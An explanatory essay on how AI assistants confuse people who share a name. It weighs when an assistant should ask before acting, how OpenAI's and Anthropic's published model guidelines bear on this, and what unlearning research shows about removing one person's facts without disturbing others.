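The rule for asking works only if p is roughly right. A model that has matched the name to the surgeon may be very confident about her hospital and papers, but that doesn't show that the question was about her. If the model never considered a second woman, it will put the chance of a mix-up near zero. Gemini 3.7 Flash was overconfident in this way in the test with mismatched descriptions.

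Misjudging the chance of a wrong payee can reverse the model's decision about whether to pay. If the model estimates that chance at 0.1%, the expected loss on a $2,000 payment is only $2, so it pays. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is $100.

Past outcomes are a better guide. A developer can count how often payments with a particular warning sign, such as a new payee, went to the wrong party. But it takes many cases to show that a risk is small. If none of 60 payments went wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. If asking costs $5, making a $2,000 payment without asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 0.25%, and it would take about 1,200 payments without a mistake to establish that. Few users have such a record, so a matching account number is usually more useful than an estimated error rate.

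### What do developers expect of their models?

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, comes close to giving a rule for when to ask. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A new section covers the use of memories, earlier conversations and other context. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays invoices asks first if the bank details have changed.

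OpenAI also wants the model to separate what a user said from what it inferred, and not to save a one-time request as a lasting preference. The first goal would keep the assistant from recording its guess about April as something Nora told it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use don't yet fully meet these goals.

Changed bank details are an easy case because the change is a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give little help with difficult cases. A harder case would be a first invoice from Brygga Food Services when Nora's records include only Brygga Foods and no bank details to compare.

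An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a default that resembles generic treatment. The assistant was generally supposed to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, partly to avoid trivial questions. This makes sense before the assistant knows anything about Nora, and OpenAI did not intend it to override instructions. But it gives the assistant little reason to ask Nora which month is her busiest when April seems like a reasonable guess.

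The same version favored actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users and other people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, among the 2026 version's five values. However, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. This protects the accountant less than the user, because the user can waive the precaution. He adds that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, thought the move made no practical difference, and other rules still protect private information.

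Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes three types of principal. *Understanding Principals* identifies them as Anthropic, operators and users, each warranting a different kind of trust. Operators are the companies and individuals that build products on Claude. Search results and documents are not principals, so Claude can use information from a web page about the surgeon but is not bound by any instructions in it.

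Both companies sort participants by role. A role determines how much authority an instruction has, but Nora and Emil are both users, so their role can't show which of them is writing. It also can't show which Nora Halvik a question is about. In the 2025 version, OpenAI noted that in some applications the assistant can't know whether the user and the developer are different people. Cornelißen's summary of the new section on context includes no rule for people who share a name. A model would have to work one out from the general guidance on ambiguity.

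### Which remedy suits which kind of merging?

| Remedy | Namesake merging | Generic treatment | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking or abstaining | Helps if the assistant notices the ambiguity | Helps if it asks about the individual | Helps if someone remembers who said what |
| Stating which person is meant | Lets the reader catch the error | Helps only if the assistant presents its guess as a guess | Lets the reader catch the error |
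| Permanent identifiers | Help if sources use them too | Don't help | Help with messages and saved notes |
| Access checks outside the model | Help with payees, not with answers | Don't help | Prevent misuse of accounts, not false statements |
| Correcting or removing facts | Can break a false link | Helps only with a saved profile | Helps with a saved note |

Stating which person an answer is about often takes less effort than asking. "I found a heart surgeon named Nora Halvik, but no accountant" is only a few words, and the restaurant owner can see the mismatch immediately. This is less useful if the search found a different accountant with the same name, because the owner may not know enough to object. It also comes too late if the assistant has already sent a payment.

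Researchers recommended using a permanent identifier, such as an account number, to stop people posing as an agent's owner. Such an identifier works only where both sides use it. An assistant can compare companies' registration numbers, but the web has no similar number for the accountant.

Checks outside the model can stop an action even when the model is wrong about whom it concerns. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents with secure sign-ins, rules that users set, and a separate check before the agent acts. Such a check is most useful against mistaken identity if it compares account owners or payment details, because a second model that reads the same unlabeled note could make the same mistake.

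### Can a provider change one person's facts without affecting others?

The provider can correct a false link between the two women in a saved note or search index by changing a single record. But a model's stored knowledge has no separate record for each person. Developers can instead edit the model by adjusting its weights to replace one fact with another, or use unlearning, which aims to remove the fact.

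*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* sets a demanding standard for removal. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) requires the model to be as uncertain about the fact as a model that never saw it in training. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p·log p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. With base-2 logarithms, a model that considers 800 birthplaces equally likely has an entropy of about 9.6 bits, and one that is certain of a single birthplace has an entropy of 0. If a model forgets the surgeon's birthplace but confidently gives the accountant's instead, the entropy is still near 0, so the removal has failed and produced a new case of merging. In a well-behaved chatbot, a refusal or an admission of ignorance would be a sign that the removal had worked.

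Making a model unlearn a fact about one person can also disrupt its recall of facts about other people, because they depend on some of the same internal activity. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also disrupted its recall of superficially similar facts. The model's internal activity was very similar for all of these facts, so a change aimed at one affected the others.

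Two people can be similar in their lives or only in how questions about them are worded. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) uses the example of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian. Removing facts about him from a model might affect its answers about other Italian historians of his period. Removing his birth date might also affect its answer to "When was Donald Trump born?", because that question has the same form. When two people share a name, the same question about each has identical wording, including the name.

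The clearest figures come from a test on invented authors in *Confess What You Know* (2026). For a tenth of these authors, the researchers used gradient ascent, a simple method that adjusts the model's weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Questions about | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
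|---|---|---|
| Authors the model should forget | 0.979 | 0.542 |
| Other invented authors | 0.981 | 0.566 |
| Real authors | 0.943 | 0.909 |

The model's scores fell almost as much for the invented authors it was supposed to remember as for those it was supposed to forget, while its scores for real authors fell little. This fits the idea that making a model forget some people does the most damage to its knowledge of similar people. But the model had learned about all the invented authors in the same round of extra training, which could also explain why their scores fell together. Scores for real authors were lower, at 0.730 and 0.820, with two other lists of facts to forget. Methods more careful than gradient ascent may also do less damage.

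How often a person appears in training also affects how completely a model unlearns facts about them. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) had a very small model, with 20 million parameters, unlearn where certain people worked. Its accuracy on questions about them fell below 20%, but it could still reproduce considerably more of the common facts than the rare ones when writing biographies. A removal that seems to have worked may therefore leave more facts about a famous person than about an obscure one.

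The same experiment reduced accuracy on other questions by 25%, although performance on the facts chosen for protection never fell below 0.99. A provider that checks only those facts could miss the damage, which can also be hard to recognize. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives an example that concerns a group rather than an individual. When asked about broad claims about Islamic people, the original model warned of stereotypes, but after one unlearning procedure it brought up the film *The English Patient*.

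These experiments tested unlearning, not editing, and none compared two people with the same name. Researchers could make that comparison by measuring the model's answers about the accountant before and after removing a fact about the surgeon, again with a matched control name. Until then, correcting the documents and notes a model reads is safer than changing its weights for one person.

### Would constant questions make an assistant useless?

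They would if the assistant asked every time. Suppose Nora's assistant makes 190 purchases of $20 and ten payments of $2,000. Each has a 5% chance of going to the wrong payee, and asking costs $5 each time.

| Policy | Cost of questions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $1,190 | $1,190 |
| Always ask | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Ask only before the large payments | $50 | $190 | $240 |

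Always asking looks slightly better than never asking, but only if Nora reads every question. In 2025, OpenAI warned that repeated confirmations of trivial steps could get users into the habit of approving everything. If unnecessary questions about small purchases got Nora into that habit and she missed half the errors, always asking would cost $1,000 in questions and $595 in losses, more than never asking.

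An assistant can also combine questions. In an example from the same document, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and the account it will use, then asks once for approval. Saving an answer spreads the cost of asking over later tasks. If Nora says September is her busiest month and the assistant uses this for ten plans, a question that cost $5 to ask comes to 50 cents per plan.

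### Does better identification require more personal data?

Identifying people more reliably can reduce their privacy. An assistant that knows Nora's town, employer and birth date can rule out more namesakes, but it also has more personal information about her. A permanent number attached to every page about her would prevent many mix-ups, but it would also make it easy for anyone to collect those pages, which her obscurity now makes difficult.

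But the assistant only has to distinguish her from the people it might confuse her with. It would take about 33 yes-or-no answers to pick one person out of eight billion, but only one to choose between two people. Asking "The accountant or the surgeon?" is enough, and nobody has to reveal a birth date. An identifier can be a random number with no meaning outside one service. Software can also compare a payee's bank details with Nora's records and show the model only whether they match.

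A clarifying question can reveal something private. If the assistant asks Emil whether he means the Nora who is on sick leave, it has told him about the leave. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a related example from OpenAI's October 2026 document. A user who has mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model must not reveal the pregnancy. When asking a clarifying question, the assistant should likewise distinguish people by details that the person it is asking already knows or is allowed to see.

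An assistant may be unable to confirm a private person's identity without searching through much more of her life. In that case, it should tell the restaurant owner that it doesn't know whether the page is about the accountant, and the owner can ask her directly.
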